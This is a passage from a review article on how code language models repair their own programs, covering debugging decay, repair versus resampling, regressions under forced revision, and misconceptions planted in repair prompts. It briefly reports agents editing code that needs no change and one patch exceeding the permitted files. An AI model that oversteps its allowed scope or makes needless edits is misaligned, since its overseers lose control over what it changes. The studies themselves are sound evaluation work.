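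A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 14 of the 28 failing problems have a 70% chance of repair in every round and the other 14 have a 5% chance. The expected numbers of repairs in rounds 1 to 4 are then 10.5, 3.6, 1.5 and 0.9, with 11.5 problems left over. The actual numbers were 11, 2, 3 and 1, with 11 left over. In the example, the repair rate drops from 38% in round 1 to 7% in round 4, although the model's chance of repairing each remaining problem stays the same.

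*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) fits a curve of this kind to repeated attempts at reasoning problems. The share still unsolved after R attempts is roughly πa^R + (1 − π)b^R, where π is the share of problems that the model soon solves, a is its failure rate per attempt on those, and b is its failure rate per attempt on the rest, which is close to 1.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, interpret the decline as a loss of ability. They tested 18 models on HumanEval, with a draft and up to five repairs, and fitted an exponential curve to each model's results:

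E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts, which is about 0.5 attempts for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33) and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46). In *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025), Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

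The curve fits 13 of the models very well, one fairly well and three poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all 164 problems so quickly that there was nothing to fit. But a good fit doesn't show that a model lost any ability. In the invented case above, the model's ability never changed, yet each round's repair rate is between 53% and 64% of the previous one, which is close to exponential decay.

The index also has technical weaknesses. Its curve starts at E₀, the share of problems that the first draft solves, so the drop from drafting to the first repair seems to count as decay in debugging. The fit leaves out rounds in which a model repaired nothing, which can make the decay look slower than it was.

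Still, hard problems are only part of the explanation. Adnan and Kuhn also tried clearing the conversation partway through, so that the model started again from the problem statement, while keeping the total at six attempts. They used the fitted curve to choose when to restart. Restarting when effectiveness should have fallen by 80% improved results for all nine models tested, compared with uninterrupted repair, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.1 points. Restarting at the 50% point improved results for seven models and made them slightly worse for two.

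*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) is a follow-up with a more direct test. Adnan and Kuhn took tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve with a draft and five repairs, and drew six fresh programs for each. These solved 20 of the 40 unsolved cases on HumanEval and 22.4% of 1,014 on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks, but only 6.5% of 449 on LiveCodeBench, which has competition problems.

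So the models could solve half of the HumanEval cases that had seemed hopeless, while most of the competition problems were probably too hard for them. The models had often got stuck on a bad program. On HumanEval, 23% of the original repair attempts returned exactly the same code. Six more ordinary repairs might have solved some of these cases too, but Adnan and Kuhn didn't run that comparison.

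Which problems count as hard also depends on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the cause of each error before rewriting the program. The model left 6 problems unsolved after two repairs, compared with 11 after four repairs with the plain prompt.

### Which errors the models repair

Arimbur also sorted the failures on HumanEval by type of error. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives a wrong answer. On MBPP they repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

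These appear to be the chances of a repair at some point in the four rounds. The chance for a single attempt is much lower. On HumanEval, 119 of the seven models' 624 repair attempts succeeded (19%).

Name errors are easier to repair because Python's message includes the missing name. An assertion error points to the line of the test that failed, wherever the fault is in the program. Adnan and Kuhn express the difference in bits. If exactly one of 1,000 possible edits is right, finding it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A failed attempt that rules out one edit supplies log₂(1,000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. A model that receives only the fact that its program failed must therefore rely mostly on its own estimate of what is likely to be wrong. Many assertion messages also include the expected and actual output, which helps, but assertion errors still made up 79% of the failures left after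 five repairs on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all of them on HumanEval.

Adnan and Kuhn then annotated the failed program with the values its variables had taken during the failing test, and compared this with drawing six fresh programs. On BigCodeBench, the annotated loop solved 29.5% of the leftover tasks according to the results table (26.7% in the abstract), compared with 22.4% for fresh programs. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 4.9%, compared with 6.5%. They suggest the results differ because competition programs more often use the wrong algorithm, in which case the values accurately describe a program that takes the wrong approach. This is a sensible guess, but they didn't classify the causes of failure to check it.

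Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, tested repair on harder problems with stronger models. They took the 32 LeetCode problems that their four models had most often failed and allowed up to ten attempts. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept improving over many rounds, while the other two mostly levelled off after one or two rounds. After a wrong answer in Python, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved its program 60% of the time, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-V3. For programs that ran out of time, the rates were only 15% and 14%.

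Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next version passes more tests, so their rates are not comparable with Arimbur's. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 ran out of time on all ten attempts. Its fifth attempt passed slightly more tests than its fourth and would count as a fix, but the sixth lost that gain.

Zhang and Kothari also had no resampling baseline. They had picked the 32 problems partly because DeepSeek-R1 solved none of them in the earlier test, so some of its later success would have come from trying again. They also raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 for the repair experiment.

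Better feedback seems to help on hard problems. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares two kinds of feedback on olympiad programming problems, with at most 50 submissions per problem. In round 4, a model that received a diagnosis that included a suspected failure reached the score needed for gold. It stayed below that score when it received only the online judge's feedback.

### Revising a program or starting again

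Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made the resampling question prominent in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They counted every draft and repair in a run, then compared the run's result with that of the same number of independently generated programs.

On APPS, a set of problems from coding sites and competitions, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well when it wrote ten drafts and repaired each once as when it wrote 20 independent programs. With two drafts and ten repairs for each, it did 0.97 times as well as with 22 independent programs. Starting from varied drafts worked better than continuing to work on a few. Better feedback also helped. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

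Arimbur presents the new results as an update to the earlier finding that repair can harm weaker models. But Olausson and colleagues compared repair with resampling, so an improvement over the first draft doesn't contradict their finding. The relevant evidence is a separate comparison on HumanEval, in which four of the models also generated five independent programs per problem.

| Model | Solved with repair | Tokens | Solved with resampling | Tokens |
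| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models become more capable, which may be right. Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but the token figures don't support this.

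Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling always drew all five programs. For the 70B model, repair took 236 calls (164 drafts, then 28, 17, 15 and 12 repairs) and resampling took 820. Repair used more tokens per call, about 470 compared with 280. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass, and its first draws had failed on 28 problems as the drafts did, it would have needed at most 276 calls, or about 78,000 tokens at the average rate, which is less than repair used. Hard problems probably need longer programs, so the token count could be higher, but most or all of repair's token advantage would disappear.

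The comparison of pass rates mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of randomness, as Arimbur acknowledges, because repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8. At 0, the five resampled programs would have been nearly identical. The gap for the 70B model is also only four problems. In another experiment that used the same model and prompt, repair solved 87.8% of the problems after two rounds, compared with 90.9% in the main run, a difference of five problems.

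In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) removed the temperature confound by running every retry at 0.8. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder got up to eight retries on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and every method stopped once a program passed. In one condition, the model received only the original problem again. In another, it also received its failed program and a bare notice that the program was wrong. In a third, it received the failed program and the test output.

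The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the problems when it started again and 68.8% when it was given its failed program and the test output. The 3-billion model solved 77.8% and 73.5%. The 7-billion model solved 82.0% and 81.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test output did not help measurably more than the bare notice at any model size.

Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The penalty was larger for models with worse first drafts, which makes sense if they were anchored to worse programs. The choice of baseline also matters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's repair loop scored 12.2 points higher than its first draft but 6.1 points lower than resampling.

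In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) partly disagrees. In a similar experiment with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, seeing the failing code again didn't help, but concrete counterexamples from outside the model did. The choice of problems may explain the difference. İşcan used only cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed the public tests, so fresh attempts were unlikely to succeed. Verma's retries covered every failed draft, including many that a second try would fix.

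The evidence leans towards revising programs rather than writing new ones for stronger models on harder problems. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces*, fresh programs solved 26.2% of the smallest model's leftover BigCodeBench tasks but 15.9% of the largest model's, while repair with annotated values stayed between 27% and 32%. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that in competitive programming, successive refinement beats parallel generation at every token budget, and that combining the two works best. That system was also trained to check and refine answers, so its results may not carry over to a model that simply receives an error message.

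Small models should probably start over rather than revise, but capable ones can gain from revising if the feedback identifies a real fault. Arimbur's comparison fits this pattern but is too loosely controlled to establish it.

### Formatting faults and reused tests

Some of the repairs in Arimbur's curves have little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, 17.1 points, after a first score of only 73.2%. Arimbur attributes the low start partly to the model's written reasoning, which sometimes got mixed into the extracted code. Removing that text counts as a repair, just as correcting an algorithm does.

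In Arimbur's tests, Qwen3 32B gained almost three times as many points from repairs with written reasoning as without it, but its final score was lower. With reasoning, its first drafts solved 75.0% of the problems and repairs added 14.0 points, bringing the total to 89.0%. Without reasoning, its first drafts solved 87.8% and repairs added 4.9 points, bringing the total to 92.7%.

In a small trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving 0 of 50 LiveCodeBench problems to solving 8. Since 18 of the problems were easy, the initial score of 0 almost certainly reflects trouble with the required input and output format, which Arimbur names as part of the cause.

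A first repair can also give the model information it lacked when writing the draft. Kiecker and colleagues ran one tool on MBPP with and without the tests in the first prompt. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when that prompt included the tests and by 871%, or nearly tenfold, when it didn't. Arimbur's models also wrote their drafts without the tests. The effect there must be far smaller, since the drafts already solved 56–72% of the MBPP problems, but it may help explain why repair raised scores more on MBPP than on HumanEval.

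Finally, Arimbur, like EvoCodeBench, scores programs with the same tests that produce the error messages, not with separate hidden tests. Adnan and Kuhn used hidden tests on LiveCodeBench, but they also told the model when a hidden test had failed. After the ordinary repair loop, 51.7% of the programs passed the public tests, but only 31.1% passed both the public and hidden tests.

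## Forced revision and planted errors: how agents lose working code

Arimbur's repair curves could not fall, because the loop never revised a program that had passed. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, July 2026) had small open models keep revising programs after they passed. It also tested what made working programs break and whether a safeguard could prevent it.

### Three revisions, needed or not

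Gao and colleagues started from 30 wrong Python programs, each for a different HumanEval problem. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, revised each program three times, even if an earlier revision worked. The model received results only from the visible tests. A program counted as correct if it also passed two further sets of tests, which stayed sealed until all the runs had finished.

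The model received one of six kinds of feedback:

- a pass or fail verdict on the current program
- a trace, which adds the number of tests passed and up to three failures
- a verdict on the previous version
- a trace from the previous version
- no feedback
- a verdict that was always the opposite of the truth

With five random seeds, there were 900 runs, 150 for each of the six kinds of feedback. The table shows the current pass rate, in percent, for four of these kinds.

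| Feedback | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current trace | 82.0 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Current verdict | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Outdated trace | 68.7 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| None | 68.7 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

With current traces, the pass rate fell by 14.7 points in the second round, while the share of runs that had passed at least once rose from 82.0% to 84.7% and then 85.3%. By the end, 24 of the 150 runs (16.0%) had produced a correct program and then lost it, compared with 8.0% of runs with plain verdicts.

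After revision 1, 123 programs were correct, and because every run started from a wrong program, the other 27 had never been correct. In the second round, the ever-passed count rose to 127, so the model repaired four of the 27. The current count fell to 101, so it must also have broken 26 of the 123. Its repair rate was 15% and its regression rate was 21%. For the third round, we can calculate only the net change from the totals.

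The trace for a correct program shows that it passed all the visible tests, so the model broke these 26 programs just after receiving evidence that they worked. Traces were still the most useful feedback for the first revision, and the best result in the table comes from revising once with a trace and then stopping.

### Branching from identical programs

Comparing the kinds of feedback by their regression rates in these runs can mislead, because feedback also affects which programs become correct in the first place. After revision 1, 123 programs were correct with traces and 103 with no feedback. The additional programs may come from harder problems, on which the model is also more likely to break a working program. Traces could then have a higher regression rate even if they never caused the model to break a program.

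Losses per round can mislead for a similar reason. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied repeated repair of infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks. The average number of regressions per run seemed to dip in later rounds only because the runs with the most regressions tended to end early.

Gao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by freezing programs. For 27 of the 30 problems, they had both a wrong program and a correct one. They gave the model each frozen program with different kinds of feedback and had it revise the program once, again with five seeds. This let them test every kind of feedback on the same 135 starts from correct programs, and every kind except the outdated trace on the same 135 starts from wrong ones. As a control, they replaced the test report in some prompts with neutral text of the same number of characters. They then repeated everything with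 the 14-billion-parameter version of the model.

The table gives the number of programs repaired or broken, out of 135.

| Feedback | 7B: repaired | 7B: broken | 14B: repaired | 14B: broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current verdict | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| Current trace | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| None | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Outdated trace | not tested | 12 | not tested | 34 |

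The 7B model broke 5 of 135 correct programs with current traces, compared with 26 of 123 in the second round of the forced runs. One likely reason is that the new prompt explicitly allowed it to return the code unchanged. All five losses came from the same problem, and each time the model replied only that it was done and sent no code. The software treated this as an invalid patch. If it had kept the existing program instead, the model would have broken none.

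The 14B model repaired the most programs when it had no feedback, but most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The researchers had planned six comparisons for each model. After they corrected for multiple testing, only one of the twelve, which concerned outdated traces, was statistically significant.

### When another revision does harm

Whether another revision helps on average depends on how many programs are already correct. Let q be the share that are correct now, a the repair rate and b the regression rate. The model repairs a share a of the wrong programs and breaks a share b of the correct ones, so the pass rate changes by

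(1 − q)a − qb

This equals a − q(a + b), which is negative once q exceeds a/(a + b).

With neutral text, the 14B model repaired 119 of 135 wrong programs and broke 17 of 135 correct ones, so the threshold is 119/(119 + 17), or 0.875. With current traces, it repaired 120 and broke 4, so the threshold is 120/124, or about 0.97.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are already correct. With neutral text, the model would repair about 88 of the 100 wrong ones and break about 113 of the correct ones, a net loss of 25. With current traces, it would repair 89 and break 27, a net gain of 62. The repair rates are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the regression rate.

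The pass rate would also settle at this threshold if revision continued indefinitely at constant rates. Each round multiplies the pass rate's distance from the threshold by 1 − a − b. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses this to argue that a long enough run will end with most answers correct if a is greater than b. For the 14B model with neutral text, 1 − a − b is about −0.01, so the pass rate would be close to 87.5% after one round, whether it started at 20% or 100%.

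The two-state model assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds, that every wrong program is equally likely to be repaired, and that every correct one is equally likely to break. *MarkovScale* (2026), which models repeated revision in the same way, calls the model a deliberate simplification and reports that the rates are stable enough for accurate predictions.

The rates weren't stable in the forced runs. With current traces, the 7B model repaired 82% of the wrong programs in the first round but 15% in the second. Its rates from the frozen programs give a threshold of 0.96 and predict that a second revision would raise the pass rate from 82% to about 94%, but the pass rate fell to 67%. The rates from the second round itself give a threshold of only 0.41.

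Part of this gap is probably because the easier programs get repaired first, as in Arimbur's experiment. The different prompts may explain much of the rest. Either way, the 14B model's threshold of 0.97 applies only to a single revision of programs like the frozen ones, so it doesn't mean that an agent can safely keep revising until 97% of its programs work.

For a single program, q can be the probability that it is correct, given the evidence so far. An agent should then usually stop once its program has passed a thorough set of tests. If the program has just failed, the agent can revise it without risking the loss of working code. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that a threshold rule consistently did better than a fixed number of rounds.

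Without tests, the threshold can be very low. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs without test results or memory of earlier rounds. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, making one small edit at a time, broke 29.3% of correct programs per round and repaired 6.2% of wrong ones, which gives a threshold of about 0.17. When it rewrote the whole file instead, it broke only 16.5% of correct programs per round.

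Some of these runs never settled on one version of the program. In one, the model changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, changed it back in the next round, and explained both edits as bug fixes. Some loops alternated between a correct program and a wrong one.

The rates also depended on whether a run had started from a correct program. With small edits, the repair rate was 6.2% in runs that had and 2.3% in runs that had started from a wrong one. A program that worked one edit ago may need only that edit undone, while one that never worked may need a new algorithm. Each new version in this experiment depended only on the text of the last one, but labeling that text as correct or wrong left out information that affected the chance of repair.

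### Feedback about an earlier version

An agent can easily end up with outdated feedback, for example by editing a file after its last test run. Gao and colleagues simulated this by giving the model a correct program with the failure trace from an incorrect one, presented as if it described the current code. The 14B model broke 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 when the trace was current, a difference of 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0).

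One problem involves a cipher that shifts each letter by four places, and the wrong program shifted by 12. When the 7B model saw the correct program with the old trace, it changed the 4 back to 12 with all five seeds. The inputs and expected outputs in the trace were accurate, and the only false information was that the current program had failed on them.

The 14B model also broke 17 programs when it received neutral text, so outdated information doesn't account for all 34 losses. The difference between 34 and 17 was not significant after correction. Long but irrelevant text seems to encourage editing. The model changed the code in 81.5% of cases with outdated traces and 77.8% with neutral text, but only 47.4% with current traces. If every loss came from an edit, the model broke a program about once in three edits with outdated traces, once in six with neutral text and once in 16 with current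 traces.

The 34 losses came from 12 of the 27 problems, and the 14B model no longer failed on the cipher. The effect looks real, but the rate could be very different on another set of problems.

The obvious precaution is to label every test result with the version of the code that produced it and discard any result that doesn't match the current version. When applied to the recorded results, this rule blocks all the losses with outdated traces, 12 for the 7B model and 34 for the 14B model, but it does not catch feedback that is current but misleading.

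Much stronger agents also have trouble with outdated information. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar branching method on repository tasks. They saved an agent's run partway through and continued it twice, once normally and once after a change to the code, the tools, the requirements or the evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the normal continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. On the scenarios with outdated evidence, none of the 17 systems ever succeeded in both continuations.

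Success required passing every check, including one on whether the agent had looked at the current state again, so an agent could write correct code and still fail. That zero is therefore not a regression rate. In one case, the agent regained access to current information and then edited the code without checking it again. The original tests passed, but the run failed because the agent hadn't made a fresh check and its patch went beyond the permitted files or lines.

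Deleting old text may help. In a follow-up with five systems, Huang and colleagues first added a notice of the change, then added a refreshed view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6.0 to 8.7 points, and removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports a related effect on reasoning problems. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, became less accurate as it refined its own earlier answers, while a majority vote over independent answers steadily improved.

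### Keeping the last good version

If revision can break a working program, an agent could stop once the program works. Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to their 900 recorded runs. The simplest rule accepted the first version that the model declared finished. It accepted a program in 99.8% of runs, but 29.5% of those programs were wrong. Requiring the visible tests to pass as well lowered the acceptance rate to 79.7%, but only 2.4% of the accepted programs were wrong. The added requirement raised the share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program from 70.3% to 77.8%, and the average number of revisions from 1.03 to 1.55.

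DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was a less dependable judge than Qwen2.5-14B. When each accepted 70% of the revisions, 24.0% of those DeepSeek accepted were wrong, compared with 4.1% for Qwen. Using a model from a different developer mostly made the judging worse, rather than catching errors that a Qwen judge would miss.

The researchers then tested a fuller guard in new runs. It discarded feedback that didn't match the current code, accepted a revision only if it passed an extra set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. The guard goes further than EvoCodeBench's rule of handing in the best submission because it also determines which program the model revises next. The 7B model started from the same 27 wrong and 27 correct programs, with and without the guard, using five seeds and up to three steps, for a total of 540 runs.

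| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Accepted and wrong | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
| Accepted and correct | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The guard prevented every observed loss, but all 13 losses in the unguarded runs came from three problems, so even this difference was not statistically significant. The guard also led to seven fewer repairs, possibly because a revision can fix part of a fault and still fail the extra tests. The guard discards such a revision, and the model has to start again from the old program.

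Before the trial, the researchers set two conditions for success. The guard had to reduce the number of wrong programs accepted, and it could not lower the share of runs with an accepted, correct program by more than five points. It met neither condition. Only one wrong program was accepted without the guard, so there was little room for improvement. That share fell by 3.0 points, but the confidence interval extended to a drop of 8.5, so the trial could not rule out a loss of more than five points.

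This result is less discouraging than it seems. If "repaired" means correct at the end of the run, the guarded runs finished with 228 correct programs and the unguarded runs with 222, although the guarded agent approved fewer of its correct programs. The trial can't show which parts of the guard helped or hurt, because they were all switched on together.

A guard can catch only the failures that its tests detect. On the recorded branches from frozen programs, the extra tests would have caught all 19 programs that the 7B model broke but missed two of the 69 that the 14B model broke.

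Gao and colleagues also tried the guard on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, where agents had to search and edit a whole repository. The agents solved so few of these that the results provide almost no evidence about the guard. Four models made 288 runs each, and only 27 of the 1,152 runs ended with an accepted patch. With Qwen2.5-14B, 276 of 288 runs used up all 15 permitted actions. That model had five patches accepted without the guard, one correct and four wrong, and none with it. The guard met the requirement not to lose more than five percentage points of correct completions, but it could not have failed, since the rate without it was already below five percent.

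In a further 576 runs with a model called Devstral, varying the maximum number of revisions from one to eight had no significant effect. The agents rarely reached the limit, so this doesn't show that the number of revisions is unimportant.

The function-level results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, on public problems that may have been in their training data. The 27 frozen problems were also ones that the 7B model had already solved. The exact rates are therefore unlikely to hold for current frontier models.

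Newer models still break working code. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where agents extend web applications over a series of requests, 5.2% of the tests that had passed no longer fully passed after a later request. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), regressions were the most common kind of new failure for nine of ten models. The requirements change between versions in both benchmarks, so these figures can't be put directly into the threshold formula.

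Newer agents also tend to edit code that needs no change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the correct fixes for 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the bug reports. The agents still changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation. The study did not check whether the edits broke anything, so some may have been harmless.

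When a prompt told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, it correctly made no change in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. But on 150 tasks with a faulty fix already in place, the same prompt increased how often it wrongly made no change, from 77.3% to 93.6%. The guard trial showed the same trade-off, with a smaller increase in missed repairs.

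### Planting a misconception

Outdated traces mislead a model about whether its program works. A model can also start with a wrong idea about a bug's cause or fix. In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) planted such ideas at chosen points in a repair and examined how the resulting programs failed.

Skarich built two repair tasks from real Python packages, adding a new feature and a fault to each. PersistQueue stores a queue of records on disk. Its new function should claim several records at once, or none if anything goes wrong. The faulty version saves each claim separately, so if the second claim fails, the first record stays claimed. NetworkX finds shortest paths. Its new option accepts a rule that forbids certain roads depending on the depot where a route began. The faulty version keeps only the shortest route to each junction, so it may discard a longer route from another depot even when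 only that route is allowed to continue.

The main prompts contained the bug report, an explanation of the bug and a plan for fixing it. Skarich wrote 11 misconceptions for the queue and eight for the path search, each as both an explanation and a plan. One was that setting every claimed record back to "ready" after an error has the same effect as cancelling the whole operation, which is wrong because another user of the queue could see the records as claimed in the meantime.

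The misconception appeared in the explanation, the plan, or both. When it appeared in only one, the other was correct. Each request produced one program, which Skarich tested afterwards. Of 1,844 requests, 1,633 produced code that could be tested.

| Task | Failed with wrong explanation | Failed with wrong plan | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queue | 59 of 270 (21.9%) | 145 of 265 (54.7%) | 32.2 points |
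| Path search | 101 of 189 (53.4%) | 156 of 188 (83.0%) | 28.9 points |

The adjusted difference compares the two conditions with the same mix of misconceptions, models and settings. Skarich writes these differences as percentages, but they are percentage points. A wrong plan made failure about 2.4 times as likely for the queue and 1.5 times as likely for the path search. When the plan was wrong, a matching wrong explanation added only 6.3 points for the queue and 2.2 for the path search, and the second figure could easily be chance.

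The models differed greatly on the queue task, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced only two correct programs out of 174 across all conditions, so the position of the misconception could hardly affect its results. The other two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 Nano, together failed in about 4% of cases with a wrong explanation and about 44% with a wrong plan. They could evidently ignore a wrong explanation when they had a correct plan.

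Wrong explanations can still do harm in practice, because an agent that misunderstands a bug will usually base its own plan on that misunderstanding, and no one will give it a correct one. In Skarich's comparison, when the explanation and the plan in the prompt conflicted, the model followed the plan. This is unsurprising, since the plan tells the model what code to write.

The more novel finding is that different misconceptions led programs to fail in different ways. Skarich ran separate checks for each requirement, such as whether the queue recovers after an error and whether other users can see unfinished work. With the "set back to ready" plan, 23 of 25 programs failed only the checks on unfinished work. With a plan to delete the claimed records and insert them again, 44% failed only those checks, 28% also failed to recover properly, and 24% passed everything. On the path search, when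 the plan checked the depot's rule only on the first road, the main failure was illegal routes, which occurred in 21 of 25 programs.

Several misconceptions produced the same failures, so a failure isn't enough to identify the misconception behind it. Still, these checks give a developer more information than a single failed verdict. Skarich suggests checking a plan against the software's requirements before the agent turns it into code, but didn't test whether this leads to better repairs.

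The models in this experiment never saw a test result or revised a program, so it can't show whether an agent would notice the misconception later. With a wrong explanation, 53.4% of path-search programs failed, but we can't tell how many would have failed anyway. Only 45 of the tested programs came from prompts with both a correct explanation and a correct plan, too few for a good baseline. Skarich also read only 12 of the programs to see whether the models had followed the planted idea.

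Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, used a loop. They gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, with either a correct diagnosis or a confident but wrong one. GPT-5.3 Codex fixed 518 programs with the correct diagnosis and 459 with the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 485 with the correct diagnosis and 323 with the wrong one. When asked separately about the wrong diagnoses, the models mostly recognized that they were wrong.

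When a wrong diagnosis had made a program worse, Jaiswal and colleagues continued for up to five rounds, giving the model a new wrong diagnosis and a failing test in each. The failing tests contradicted the diagnoses, but the models became no more likely to recover in later rounds. The researchers then stopped giving diagnoses and let the models try to repair the programs on their own for up to five more rounds, but most of the programs never recovered.

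Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the damage was irreversible, since the models had done much better when they started from the original faulty programs. But the two groups contained different problems. The damaged programs came from problems that the model had failed to solve through every round of bad advice, and these may have been harder to begin with. To separate the effects of damage and difficulty, they would need to start the same model from the original and damaged versions of each program, as Gao and colleagues did with their frozen programs.

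## Comparing the paths of agents that fix repository issues

In the experiments on short Python problems, every round produces a complete program, so an evaluator can test each version. An agent that fixes a repository issue submits one patch at the end, often after dozens of steps, and its log doesn't mark any earlier state as a finished attempt. The agent searches for the relevant file, reads parts of several others, runs a script to reproduce the bug and edits a function. It may then find that a second function needs the same change. A failed test between those two edits would give us little information, because the code is only half changed.

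Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare the steps themselves. They can check the steps against the fix the project's developers accepted, or search the log for revealing patterns, such as many searches in a row without an edit.

### Precision and recall against the developers' fix

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, use the developers' fix, or reference patch, as the standard. Their method, TRAJEVAL, sorts an agent's steps into three stages. Searching covers the files that the agent opened, reading covers the functions that appeared in its tools' output, and editing covers the functions that it changed. A file or function counts as relevant only if the reference patch changes it. Each stage gets two scores:

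precision = relevant items the agent reached / all items the agent reached

recall = relevant items the agent reached / all relevant items

An early version of the paper includes a simple case, issue 10880 in the web framework Django. The reference patch changes one function in one file. GPT-5 opened six files, including the right one, so its search precision was 1/6 (0.17) and its search recall was 1. Its tools displayed 90 functions, including the right one, so its read precision was 1/90 (0.01) and its read recall was 1. It changed two functions, including the right one, so its edit precision was 0.5 and its edit recall was 1. GPT-5's patch resolved the issue.

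On Django issue 11400, the reference patch changes four functions in three files. GPT-5 opened all three files and read all four functions, but edited only two of the four. Qwen3-32B never opened any of the three files. Both runs count as plain failures in the resolve rate, although GPT-5 needed to carry its change through to the other functions and Qwen3-32B needed help finding the code at all. (The paper gives GPT-5's edit recall as 0.33, but two out of four is 0.50.)

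Kim and colleagues applied the method to 16,758 runs. They used three agents (SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, which works only through shell commands) and seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models with 8 to 480 billion parameters. The tasks were the 500 Python issues in SWE-bench Verified and 382 issues in PolyBench Verified, which also covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are missing from the LiveSWEAgent runs because of technical errors.

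All three agents had low precision. In the early version, average read precision was between 0.04 and 0.06. The researchers' conclusion that agents inspect 17 to 25 times more functions than necessary is too strong, because an agent often has to read code that it doesn't need to change, such as the functions that call the faulty one. The method also counts every function in a file that the agent displays in full. Files that the reference patches change contain 102 functions on average, so an agent that opened only the right file could still have a read precision of 0.01 or 0.02.

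### Failing after reaching the right code

Kim and colleagues sort failed runs by the earliest stage at which recall fell below 0.5. If recall was at least 0.5 at every stage, they conclude that the agent edited the right functions but wrote a wrong patch. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in each category for three of the models running in SWE-agent.

| Benchmark | Model | Missed the files | Missed the functions | Edited the wrong place | Right place, wrong patch |
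| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 66.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 45.5 |
| PolyBench Verified | GPT-5 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| PolyBench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28.0 | 39.8 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
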